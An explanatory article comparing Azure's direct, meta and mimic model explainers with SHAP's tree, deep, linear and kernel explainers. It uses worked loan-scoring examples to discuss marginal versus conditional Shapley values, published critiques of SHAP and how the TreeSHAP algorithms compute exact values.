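# Explaining black-box models: SHAP's tree, deep and kernel explainers compared with mimic models

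## What are direct, meta and mimic explainers?

A model explainer is a program that works out how much each input to a trained machine-learning model contributed to the model's output. In its 2019 Azure Machine Learning toolkit, Microsoft divided these programs into direct explainers, which each wrap one specific explanation method, and meta explainers, which inspect the model and pick a direct explainer for it. A mimic explainer, or global surrogate, trains a second model to imitate the original and then explains that second model.

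In Microsoft's terms, the user chooses the method with a direct explainer, and the software chooses it with a meta explainer. A mimic explainer is one specific method, so it counts as direct even though it examines a copy of the model rather than the model itself. The explainers from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, are also direct.

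### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a trained model to score loan applications, and a rejected applicant wants to know why. The loan officer can see the inputs (missed payments, total debt, age of the account) and the score, but not how the inputs led to the score. The model is a black box, which means its workings are either kept secret or too complex for people to understand.

The lender can inspect a model whose workings are complex, but not one whose workings are hidden. If it buys scores from a vendor over the internet, it has no copy of the model and can only send in applications and collect answers. If it trained its own ensemble of five hundred decision trees, it has every threshold on disk, and a program can follow them even though a loan officer can't by eye. Microsoft's documentation for its tools doesn't apply this distinction consistently. It defines "opaque-box" models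 as those "for which you have no information about their internal workings", which fits the bought scores but not the tree ensemble. Yet the code reference for Interpret-Community, the open-source package behind those tools, lists its main explainer as type "blackbox" in *interpret_community.tabular_explainer module*, although that explainer uses methods that read trees and network layers wherever it can.

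The officer wants a feature attribution, a number for each input feature that measures how much it contributed to one prediction. If an applicant's refusal score is 0.8 and the average is 0.5, the difference of 0.3 might split into 0.25 for a missed payment, 0.1 for high debt and −0.05 for a long-standing account. This explanation is local because it concerns a single case. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all the data, such as which features a loan model relies on in general. It can mislead about a particular applicant, because the age of the account may hardly matter for most people but still have determined one applicant's refusal.

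Some methods only work at the global level. Permutation feature importance, which the Azure toolkit also offers, shuffles one column of the data at a time and measures how much the model's performance changes. This shows which features matter to the model overall, but it can't explain the decision about an individual applicant.

Before training, a lender's software will often turn a column such as "type of employment" into several yes-or-no columns, so the "feature" in an attribution can be the original column or one of the new ones. The Azure toolkit computes attributions for the columns the model receives, then aggregates those that came from the same original column, according to Microsoft's *Use the Python interpretability package to explain ML models & predictions (preview)*. Microsoft also warns in the guide that its explanations rest on many approximations and are not the "cause" of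 a prediction. A large attribution for missed payments describes what the model did with that input and is not evidence that clearing the arrears would make the applicant a better risk.

Methods also differ in what they need from the model. A model-specific method uses the internals of one kind of model, so it works only on that kind. SHAP's tree explainer, for example, works on decision trees and ensembles of them. A model-agnostic method only needs to send the model inputs and get back predictions. SHAP's kernel explainer and the mimic explainer both work this way. Seldon, which publishes the Alibi explanation library, makes the same distinction between "white-box" and "black-box" methods. SHAP includes explainers of both kinds, which is one more reason not to treat "SHAP or mimic" as the basic choice.

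### Where "direct" and "meta" come from

By 2018, many explanation tools were available. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018) lists commercial implementations in DataRobot, H2O Driverless AI, SAS Visual Data Mining and Machine Learning, and Zest AutoML, and points to many open-source packages. It also warns that people can misuse such techniques, for instance as "faulty safeguards for harmful black-boxes". Microsoft's contribution in 2019 was mostly to put several existing libraries behind one interface.

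The terms "direct explainer" and "meta explainer" appear in Microsoft's published summary of its seminars on ethics in AI at the University of California, Berkeley, on September 9 to 11, 2019. The direct explainers came from libraries that Microsoft had integrated into its toolkit, so they all took in models the same way and returned results in the same format. Users who were comfortable with the original library could still call it without the toolkit's wrapper. The three meta explainers, for tabular data, text and images, were built on top of the direct ones. Each automatically selected a method based on the user's model and data.

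The mimic explainer was one of four direct explainers that Microsoft names in its description of release 1.0.85 of the azureml-explain-model package. Advanced users could call each one individually. The kernel and mimic explainers were for black-box models, the tree explainer for tree-based models, and the deep explainer for neural networks. The sample code from Berkeley adds permutation feature importance, and the Berkeley summary also mentions LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction.

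In the package description, Microsoft calls the mimic explainer "faster but less accurate than the KernelExplainer". The same line appears in another release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The description includes no figures for speed or accuracy and doesn't define accuracy, so the claim is best read as a rule of thumb from the package's developers.

"Direct" also has a different meaning outside Azure. In *White box explanations*, notes on interpretable models, Wenink calls an explanation direct when a person can read the model's own components, such as the coefficients of a linear regression, and refers to the toolkit AI Explainability 360 for that usage. A kernel explainer is direct in Azure's sense but not in Wenink's.

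### What the automatic choice selects

A lender's data are tabular, so the relevant meta explainer is TabularExplainer. In 2019 it chose among SHAP's tree, deep and kernel explainers. Interpret-Community has since added a branch for linear models, and the rule in Interpret-Community's *Supported Models* is now this:

| Original model | Explainer that TabularExplainer runs |
|---|---|
| Decision trees and ensembles of trees | SHAP TreeExplainer |
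| Deep neural networks | SHAP DeepExplainer |
| Linear models | SHAP LinearExplainer |
| Anything else | SHAP KernelExplainer, or its version for graphics processors |

The rule selects an explainer that uses the model's structure if SHAP has one, and otherwise selects the kernel explainer, which only queries the model. In Interpret-Community's example code, the model is a support vector machine trained on breast-cancer data. It has no trees or layers, and it isn't linear with the example's settings, so it belongs in the bottom row. The package also lets users wrap a model's prediction function when the model doesn't fit the expected format. The function alone doesn't reveal the model's structure, so a wrapped model presumably gets the kernel explainer too, even if it is a tree ensemble.

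No row of the table leads to a mimic explainer. For tabular data, the meta explainers have only ever chosen among SHAP explainers, although Microsoft said in 2019 that meta explainers in general draw on "SHAP, LIME, Mimic, etc." A user who wants a mimic has to call MimicExplainer by name and choose the type of model to imitate the original: a LightGBM model (an ensemble of decision trees), a linear regression, a linear model fitted by stochastic gradient descent, or a single decision tree.

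Microsoft's current product, the Responsible AI dashboard, combines explanation with tools for error analysis and fairness. Microsoft says it became generally available in Azure on November 10, 2022. The only technique Microsoft lists for explaining tabular models in the dashboard is a LightGBM mimic, which SHAP's tree explainer then explains. Text and image models get other methods, including versions of SHAP that treat words or patches of an image as features. For the lender with five hundred trees, TabularExplainer would run the tree explainer on those trees directly, whereas the dashboard, going by Microsoft's list, would train new trees to imitate them and run the tree explainer on the new ones.

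Microsoft classes the combination as model-agnostic, which is accurate in terms of access, since LightGBM needs only the original model's predictions. It also counts a LightGBM mimic as "intrinsically interpretable", which is harder to justify. A person can read a small decision tree, but an ensemble of several hundred is readable mainly in the sense that the tree explainer can process it. Microsoft doesn't explain there why it chose this pairing, but speed and the convenience of using one method for every model are plausible reasons.

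A tutorial that covers direct and meta explainers probably teaches a retired product. PyPI's *azureml-explain-model* page has a deprecation notice that directs users to two successors, azureml-interpret and interpret-community. Azureml-interpret takes its explainers from Interpret-Community, and its key class, according to Microsoft's *interpret Package*, is a wrapper around the mimic explainer. But azureml-interpret belongs to version 1 of Azure's Python development kit, which Microsoft deprecated on March 31, 2025, with support to end on June 30, 2026. Board's *Azure ML*, a help page from a software vendor whose product used the kit, confirms that support stopped on that date. Existing code continues to run, though Microsoft warns of security risks and of changes that could break it.

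Microsoft removed the older charts from Azure's web interface earlier. Smith (2025), in *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*, asked on a support forum where they had gone. A Microsoft moderator replied in March 2025 that the company had removed the model explanations tab and that users should move to the Responsible AI dashboard. Interpret-Community remains available as open source, but is a self-described "experimental repository".

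### What each explainer needs

Which of these methods the lender can run depends partly on background data, the sample of inputs from which an explainer takes values for the features it treats as unknown. The lender could use past loan applications as this sample.

| Explainer | Model internals | Queries to the model | Data | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP tree | Splits and leaf values of every tree | None | Background data optional | No |
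| SHAP deep | Layers and activations of the network | Runs the network on the case and on background data | Background data | No |
| SHAP linear | Coefficients | None | Feature averages, plus correlations if the user wants to account for them | No |
| SHAP kernel | None | Many for each explained prediction | Background data | No |
| Mimic | None from the original; the mimic's own when reading it | One for each training row | Inputs on which to train the mimic | Yes |

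The lender that buys its scores from a vendor can use only the kernel and mimic explainers. The kernel explainer sends the vendor's model a new batch of queries for every refusal it explains, while the mimic explainer sends all its queries before training and afterwards needs only the mimic. This difference matters when the vendor charges per score or limits the number of requests.

The Azure wrappers are somewhat less flexible than the methods in the table. Both TabularExplainer and MimicExplainer require some training data at setup, even if the underlying method is a tree explainer that can work without it. MimicExplainer also has an option to oversample those data before training, which Interpret-Community recommends when a dataset has fewer rows than columns. The lender therefore needs access to suitable data as well as to the model, and a vendor that trained the model may not share the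 applications it trained the model on.

### The Shapley value

The tree, deep, linear and kernel explainers all compute or approximate Shapley values, but they use different methods. Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a fair way to divide a payoff that several players produce together. If the players join the game one at a time, the change in the payoff when a player enters is that player's marginal contribution, which usually depends on who has already joined. A player's Shapley value is the average of these marginal contributions over all orders in which the players can join.

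A SHAP value is a Shapley value in which the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. For a player to "join" means that the feature's value becomes known. A coalition S is the set of features treated as known, and the value function v(S) is the model's expected output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest are averaged out. With n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

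φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The right-hand bracket is the marginal contribution of i to that coalition. The left-hand bracket is a weight, namely the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange the features ahead of it and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those behind.

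Microsoft's description of SHAP as averaging a feature's contribution "across all possible combinations of features" is nearly right, but the combinations are not weighted equally. With three features, a feature's contribution gets a weight of 1/3 when it is added to neither of the others, 1/3 when it is added to both, and 1/6 for each case where it is added to just one. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three warning signs are all present and 0 otherwise, and the background data contain only applicants with no warning signs. For an applicant with all three, adding a sign raises the output only when the other two are already included. The Shapley weights therefore give each sign 1/3, and the shares add up to 1. A plain average over the four combinations would give each sign 1/4, leaving a quarter of the output unassigned.

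That nothing goes missing is a general property of the formula:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅)

Here N is the set of all features, so v(N) is the model's output for the applicant, and v(∅) is its average output when no features are known. The equation holds because, in any single order of joining, the first feature moves the expected output from v(∅) to a new level, each later feature moves it from there, and the last brings it to v(N). The steps therefore add up to v(N) − v(∅) in every order, and so does their average over orders. For the loan officer, this means that the attributions account for the whole gap between this applicant's score and the average score. How they divide that gap depends on v, and the rule for averaging out the unknown features is still open, so the division may not be the one the officer would find most natural.

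The formula also takes a lot of computation. It needs a separate average for each coalition of features, and the number of coalitions grows from four with two features to more than a million with twenty. Much of the difference between the explainers is in how they avoid this computation.

A small example fixes the numbers. The lender's model sees two yes-or-no features: A is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, and B is 1 if the applicant has high debt. The two nearly always go together. Out of every 100 past applicants, 49 have both, 49 have neither, one has only a missed payment and one has only high debt:

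P(1,1) = P(0,0) = 0.49 and P(1,0) = P(0,1) = 0.01

The model f = A outputs 1 (refuse) for anyone who has missed a payment and 0 (accept) for everyone else, regardless of debt. The applicant has both problems, so the input is (1,1) and the output is 1.

Marginal SHAP, also called interventional SHAP, draws values for the unknown features from the background data, regardless of the known values. With nothing known, the expected output is the share of past applicants with a missed payment, 0.49 + 0.01, so v(∅) = 0.5. If A is known to be 1, the output is 1 whatever B is, so v({A}) = 1. If only B is known, A is still drawn from all the background data, half of which has A = 1, so v({B}) = 0.5. With both known, v({A,B}) = 1.

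| Order of joining | Expected output at each stage | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Averaging over the two orders gives a marginal SHAP value of 0.5 for the missed payment (A) and 0 for high debt (B), which add up to 1 − 0.5, as they must. The zero matches the model's code, in which B has no effect. It also depends on computing v({B}) by pairing this applicant's high debt with payment records from the whole pool. Half of those pairings are hybrid inputs with high debt and no missed payment, a combination that only one in a hundred past applicants has. Conditional SHAP would instead draw A only from applicants with high debt, which would give B a nonzero value.

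## What does a SHAP value say about a prediction, and what does it leave out?

For the applicant with a missed payment and high debt, conditional SHAP gives 0.26 to the missed payment and 0.24 to the debt, even though the model f = A doesn't use the debt column. Marginal SHAP gave them 0.5 and 0, respectively. Both results are exact Shapley values that add up to 0.5, and they differ only because the two methods use different value functions.

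### Three ways to leave a feature out

Let x be the applicant, x_S the applicant's values for the features in coalition S, and R the remaining features. The simplest value function fills in R from one chosen case x′, the baseline:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R)

Marginal SHAP replaces that one case with a random past applicant X and takes the average:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional SHAP averages only over past applicants who share the known values:

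v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

With a single baseline, the SHAP values depend on which past applicant is used for comparison. Compared with an applicant who had neither problem, the missed payment gets 1 and the debt gets 0. Compared with one who had also missed a payment, both get 0, because the two outputs are the same and there is no difference to divide. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that marginal SHAP averages these single-baseline results over the background data. The missed payment gets 0.5 because half of the past applicants had missed a payment and half hadn't.

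The conditional calculation differs from the marginal one only in v({B}), which is 0.98 instead of 0.5 because 49 of every 50 past applicants with high debt had also missed a payment.

| Order of joining | Expected output at each stage | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0.5, 0.98, 1 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The averages are 0.26 for A and 0.24 for B. If debt and missed payments were independent, v({B}) would be 0.5 under either rule, and the two kinds of SHAP value would agree.

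The original SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), contains both rules. They defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation but, because it is hard to compute, substituted the marginal one by assuming that features are independent. They also proved that only one additive attribution satisfies three properties they considered desirable, and people often cite this theorem as a reason to prefer SHAP. But the theorem applies only once a value function has been chosen. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi list several published ways of turning a model into a game, each with its own "unique" Shapley value, and conclude that the uniqueness result loses its meaning.

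### True to the model or true to the data

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes the best case for marginal values. Its example is the loan model with perfectly correlated features, where conditional SHAP gives the unused feature 0.25. Janzing and his colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the numbers fed into the program. The program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes debt and missed payments in the world. The marginal expectation is the average output when one input is set by hand and the others keep their original distribution, so it shows what that input does. They argue that Lundberg and Lee's software was right and the theory behind it was wrong, so a better approximation of the conditional expectation would make SHAP worse.

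Sundararajan and Najmi also worry that conditional SHAP can mislead fairness audits. If a lender removes a sensitive feature from its model but the auditor's data still includes it, conditional SHAP can give that feature a large value, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model uses it. In a diabetes model that used three of ten features, they found that conditional SHAP gave nonzero values to the other seven.

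Conditional values are also unreliable when estimated directly from data. If each of an applicant's values is unique in the records (an income to the penny, say), conditioning on any one of them leaves only that applicant. The first feature added then gets credit for the whole difference between the applicant's prediction and the average, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same value, regardless of the model. Counting near matches as matches avoids this, but the results then depend on how close a match has to be.

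The argument for conditional values starts with the problems that hybrid inputs can cause. They cause none for f = A, because the formula is just as well defined for an applicant with high debt and no missed payment as for anyone else. But a neural network or a large tree ensemble was trained on few such applicants, so its output for them may be arbitrary. Some hybrids are even impossible, such as one that combines an applicant's debt and income with someone else's debt-to-income ratio.

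Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how much this matters on synthetic data with known right answers. Each case had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features showed the opposite value from the other fifteen. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, found the outliers with perfect accuracy, and a correct explanation had to give those five features the five largest SHAP values. Marginal SHAP failed in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest. Conditional SHAP failed far less often. Splicing a case that reads 0 with one that reads 1 creates a new outlier, so the marginal calculation kept comparing real outliers with artificial ones. The test favors conditional SHAP somewhat, because Frye and colleagues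 could sample from the true conditional distributions, whereas a lender has to estimate them and usually can't check the estimate.

Their other argument is that marginal SHAP can give opposite explanations for models that behave almost identically. Suppose a second model, g = B, refuses everyone with high debt. It agrees with f = A on 98 of every 100 past applicants. Marginal SHAP gives our applicant (0.5, 0) under f and (0, 0.5) under g, while conditional SHAP gives (0.26, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.26). In a more realistic example, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data, yet marginal SHAP now gave sex an overall value of zero. The conditional values for the two networks were similar. An auditor who relied on the marginal value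 would have missed any bias that remained in the predictions.

I find this convincing as an argument about audits and much less so as an argument about debugging.

A developer who has to fix a column needs to know whether the program uses A or B, and conditional SHAP barely distinguishes the two cases. Frye and colleagues also took ten features from survey data on drug use, retrained a random forest on every subset of them (1,024 forests in all), and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The conditional SHAP values of one fixed forest matched those gains. So for a good model, conditional SHAP mostly describes which features carry information about the outcome, and any other good model would get much the same values.

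Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, propose choosing between marginal and conditional SHAP values according to the purpose of the explanation. They trained a logistic regression on peer-to-peer loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set them to the average one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value of a feature is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the output changes when that feature is set to its mean.

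The second test is more informative. It used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The model was a Lasso, a regression that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP because it also gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. But switching to Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, also improved the ranking from marginal SHAP, so a biologist can change the model instead of the value function.

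Chen and colleagues consider "true to the model" the best choice for most applications. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this default separates the model from the setting where people use it, and so helps little in assessing its effect on real populations. The label is also a little generous, because marginal values are true to the lender's stored function, including its outputs for combinations of features that no applicant will have.

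### Duplicate columns

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22. One of their objections to the conditional value function is how it handles redundant features. Suppose the lender's data contain the debt column twice, as B and an identical copy C, and the model is still f = A. The missed payment now contributes 0.5 in the third of orders where it joins first and 0.02 in the rest, so its conditional value falls from 0.26 to 0.18. B and C get 0.16 each. Debt's total therefore rises from 0.24 to 0.32, more than the missed payment's value, although the model uses neither debt column and nothing about the applicant has changed.

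Chen, Covert and colleagues reply that correlated features cause trouble for many explanation methods, and for ordinary regression too, where several sets of coefficients can fit equally well. That is true, but it doesn't help the loan officer decide how many debt columns to count. Causal knowledge can help. Asymmetric Shapley values, for example, average only over orders in which causes join before their effects, so a column that merely copies another gets an attribution of zero. But Chen and colleagues note that the causal graph is unknown in the vast majority of applications. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context. Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) holds that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so it offers a ten-item checklist for studies to report the ones they made.

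An easier remedy is to treat correlated features as one feature and give them a single attribution. Debt and missed payments then get 0.5 together under both value functions, with or without the extra column. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a more general case for attributing predictions to groups of features. It proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs.

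### How interactions are split

Even with independent features, a SHAP value can combine what a feature does alone with what it does in company. For two features,

φ_A = [ v({A}) − v(∅) ] + ½ I, where I = v({A,B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅)

The term I is the interaction, the part of the payoff that appears only when both features are known. Each feature gets half of it. Sundararajan and Najmi's example is the function (x₁ + x₂)³ at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero. The inputs produce 125 and 1 separately and 216 together, so the interaction is 90. The Shapley values are therefore 125 + 45 = 170 and 1 + 45 = 46. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the function's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input, gives 180 and 36 instead.

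The same paper compares Integrated Gradients with Shapley values on the minimum of 5 and 1. Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to the smaller input. The Shapley values should be 0.5 each, because neither input raises the minimum above zero without the other. The February 2020 version prints 2.5 and −1.5, which don't follow from the paper's own definition.

SHAP can give features equal credit even when their values differ greatly. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. The expected output is zero unless all the feature values are known, so each feature gets an equal share of the output, f(x)/d. With two inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. The additivity axiom forces this result. It requires the attributions for a sum of two games to equal the sum of their attributions. Kumar and colleagues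 quote a game theory textbook that calls this axiom "not nearly so innocent" as the others. Additivity suits models that are themselves sums, but there is no obvious reason to impose it on a product.

### What would happen if a feature changed

A refused applicant probably wants to know what would change the decision. The three models below all output 1 for our applicant. Their SHAP values are calculated relative to a baseline applicant who has neither problem, and again relative to the full background data.

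| Model | Single-baseline SHAP, A and B | Marginal SHAP, A and B | Output without the missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only if both problems are present | 0.5 each | 0.255 each | 0 |
| ½A + ½B | 0.5 each | 0.25 each | 0.5 |
| Refuse if either problem is present | 0.5 each | 0.245 each | 1 |

The SHAP values are the same or nearly the same across these models, but the effect of removing the missed payment ranges from full approval to no change. With a single baseline, resetting one feature changes the output by that feature's marginal contribution when it is added last. The Shapley value averages this contribution with those from all the other positions. In the first model, the missed payment contributes 0 when it is added first and 1 when it is added last, and in the third model the reverse is true. In a linear model, a feature contributes the same amount in every position, which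 is why SHAP did so well in the loan test.

A feature can have a positive SHAP value even when raising it would lower the output. Kumar and colleagues give the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For someone with x = 1, the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the SHAP value is 2. This person might see the large positive value and try to raise x further, but the output is already at its maximum, so any change in x would lower it.

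All of this concerns changes to the model's inputs. Janzing and colleagues call marginal SHAP causal only in that sense, and explicitly make no claim about causes in the world, where features affect one another. Suppose a model scores applicants as ½A + ½B, where A is 1 for a missed payment and B is 1 for high debt. An applicant with a missed payment and little debt sees that the missed payment has a positive SHAP value, and takes out a large loan to clear the arrears. A goes from 1 to 0, B goes from 0 to 1, and the score stays at 0.5. To predict this, the lender would need to know how people clear arrears, and neither the model nor the background data contain that information. Conditional SHAP doesn't supply it either, because it uses only the association between debt and missed payments, whatever the reason for it.

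### The impossibility theorems

The table shows three models with similar attributions and different behaviour. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rich enough class of models contains a model for every combination of a feature's attribution and the way the output varies with that feature near the applicant. The theorem covers methods that, like marginal SHAP, are complete, meaning that the attributions add up as SHAP values do, and linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of their attributions.

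If a model has only one feature, that feature's SHAP value is f(x) minus the average of f. Changing the function only far from the applicant can move that average to any level. This changes the applicant's SHAP value, even though the predictions for the applicant and anyone similar stay the same.

Two models can have the same attribution for a feature even if the output rises with that feature in one and falls in the other. Someone who has only the attribution can do no better than guess at random which model produced it.

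The theorem assumes a flexible model, which *Sum-of-Parts* describes as a complex function with many linear pieces. Neural networks fit this description. The theorem doesn't apply to a linear model, where the SHAP value and the applicant's distance from the mean together reveal the coefficient. It also doesn't apply to methods that aren't complete and linear, or to a person who can also query the model. The loan officer can lower the debt figure slightly, run the model again and see which way the score moves. The theorem proves only that such models exist. How often training produces one is an empirical question, and it may rarely happen for some kinds of data.

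### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge SHAP against a standard from logic called an abductive explanation. This is a set of features that, when fixed at the applicant's values, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. No feature can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. The paper proves that exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

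A small classifier similar to those in their proofs shows how. It takes four yes-or-no features and outputs 1 if the fourth is 1 and exactly one of the first three is 0. Otherwise it outputs 0. For a case with all four features at 1, the output is 0. Fixing the first three at 1 guarantees that output, and no set of fixed features guarantees it without including all three, so the fourth feature is irrelevant. Averaging over all 16 possible inputs with equal weight, as Huang and Marques-Silva do, gives exact SHAP values of about −0.12 for each of the first three features and +0.17 for the fourth, so the irrelevant feature has the largest value. Their paper *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that such functions exist for any number of features from four up.

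Marginal and conditional SHAP give the same values in this example because the features are independent. The fourth feature gets its SHAP value from coalitions in which at least one of the first three is unknown. In each of these, learning that the fourth feature is 1 doubles the expected output. Once the first three are known, learning the fourth has no effect.

One reply is that relevance and attribution measure different things and need not agree. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) counters that some features are critical to a prediction and still get a value of 0, which will mislead users however they interpret it. This seems right about ranked bar charts, which many users read as a list of what mattered most. The value of +0.17 still correctly describes how the fourth feature moves the expected output, averaged over feature orderings.

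The logical standard also has a weakness, because a guarantee has to hold at every point in the feature space, including the impossible loan applications that Frye and colleagues object to. One combination that no applicant could have is enough to break it. Most real background data also doesn't weight all inputs equally, and the proofs don't show how often the reversals occur in trained models.

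*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that this work is more fundamental than earlier criticism, such as Kumar and colleagues', because the earlier work dealt with practical tools that only approximate Shapley values. That understates the importance of Kumar and colleagues' criticism, since their duplicate-column and product examples involve no approximation.

The proposed corrections keep Shapley's formula but change the value the game assigns to each coalition of features. In the simplest version, a coalition gets 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example above, the first three features would get 1/3 each and the fourth would get 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) cites two earlier papers by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva on such corrections, *On correcting SHAP scores* (2024) and *Towards trustable SHAP scores*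 (2025). *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) develops further scores from the same logical definitions, including one that uses the Banzhaf index, which weights all coalitions equally.

Computation is the main obstacle to rigorous attribution. Checking a guarantee means ruling out every exception, which a sample of background data can't do. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies a related score for database queries, notes that counting the abductive explanations of each size is intractable for almost any interesting class of classifiers. Huang and Marques-Silva themselves thought efficient algorithms for rigorous attribution were unlikely, even for some restricted classes.

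## How does the tree explainer work, and when is it exact?

SHAP's tree explainer computes Shapley values for decision trees and tree ensembles without evaluating every coalition of features. It has two algorithms, each exact for a different value function. The interventional algorithm computes marginal SHAP from background data. The path-dependent algorithm uses row counts stored in the model during training, and it can give two trees different Shapley values even if they compute the same function.

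### Why trees avoid the exponential sum

A decision tree puts each applicant through a series of yes-or-no tests, from the root down to a leaf, and outputs the number stored at that leaf. An ensemble adds up or averages the outputs of its trees. Shapley values are additive, so the explainer can work on each tree separately and sum the results. It can do the same with the leaves of one tree by treating each leaf as a function that outputs its stored number for applicants who reach it and 0 for everyone else.

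Such a function is an AND condition, because an applicant reaches the leaf only by passing every test on the path to it. Features that appear in none of those tests don't affect the leaf, so the explainer can ignore them there. A model with 50 features has about 10¹⁵ coalitions, but a leaf six tests deep involves at most six features, so at most 64 coalitions. The trees in an ensemble also tend to use only some of the model's features. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) found this in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three libraries for training boosted trees.

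By default, the tree explainer explains the model's raw output, which is the sum of the leaf values. For a boosted classifier, this is usually the log-odds of refusal, not the probability. A loan officer who expects the attributions to add up to the gap between two probabilities may find that they add up to a difference in log-odds instead.

### The path-dependent algorithm

To find the value of a coalition S, the path-dependent algorithm starts at the root. At a test on a known feature, it follows the branch that fits the applicant. At a test on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. A leaf with stored number c therefore adds this to v(S):

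c × (the product of one factor for each test on the path)

The factor is 1 if the feature is known and the applicant passes the test, 0 if the feature is known and the applicant fails, and the share of training examples that took that branch if the feature is unknown.

Take again the model that refuses only applicants with both a missed payment and high debt, f = A AND B. One tree for this function tests A first and then tests B for those with A = 1. Of the 100 training rows, 50 take the A = 1 branch, and 49 of those 50 have B = 1. For the applicant with both problems, the calculation runs as follows:

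- With nothing known, v(∅) = 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49.
- With only A known, the applicant takes the A = 1 branch and the algorithm splits at B, so v({A}) = 0.98.
- With only B known, the algorithm splits at A, and the applicant passes the test on B in the branch that has one, so v({B}) = 0.5.
- With both known, v({A,B}) = 1.

The missed payment gets ½(0.49 + 0.5) = 0.495 and the debt gets ½(0.01 + 0.02) = 0.015.

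With two features, there are four coalitions to check. For deeper trees, TreeSHAP groups coalitions by size, because a coalition's Shapley weight depends only on how many features it has. As it moves down a path, the algorithm updates one running total per size instead of one per coalition. Explaining one applicant then takes time of order T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the greatest depth.

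### The interventional algorithm

The interventional algorithm compares the applicant with one background row at a time, then averages the results over all rows. Lundberg and colleagues published it in 2020 without a proof that it works. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gives a proof, which also shows why the algorithm is fast.

For a given leaf, applicant and background row, if both rows fail the same test on the path, no mixture of their values can reach the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing. If both pass a test, it makes no difference whose value the explainer uses. Let X be the set of features in tests that only the applicant passes, and Z the set of features in tests that only the background row passes. If a feature belongs to both sets, because the path tests it twice with conflicting results, the leaf again contributes nothing.

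A hybrid input reaches the leaf only if it takes every feature in X from the applicant and every feature in Z from the background row. Of all the coalitions of these features, only S = X switches the leaf on. A feature in X therefore earns credit only when it is the last member of X to join and no member of Z has joined yet. A feature in Z gets a negative contribution when it joins first among Z after all of X, since it switches the leaf off. With x features in X and z features in Z, the contributions for a leaf with stored number c are

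(x − 1)! z! / (x + z)! × c for each feature in X

−x! (z − 1)! / (x + z)! × c for each feature in Z

These two formulas replace the whole sum over coalitions.

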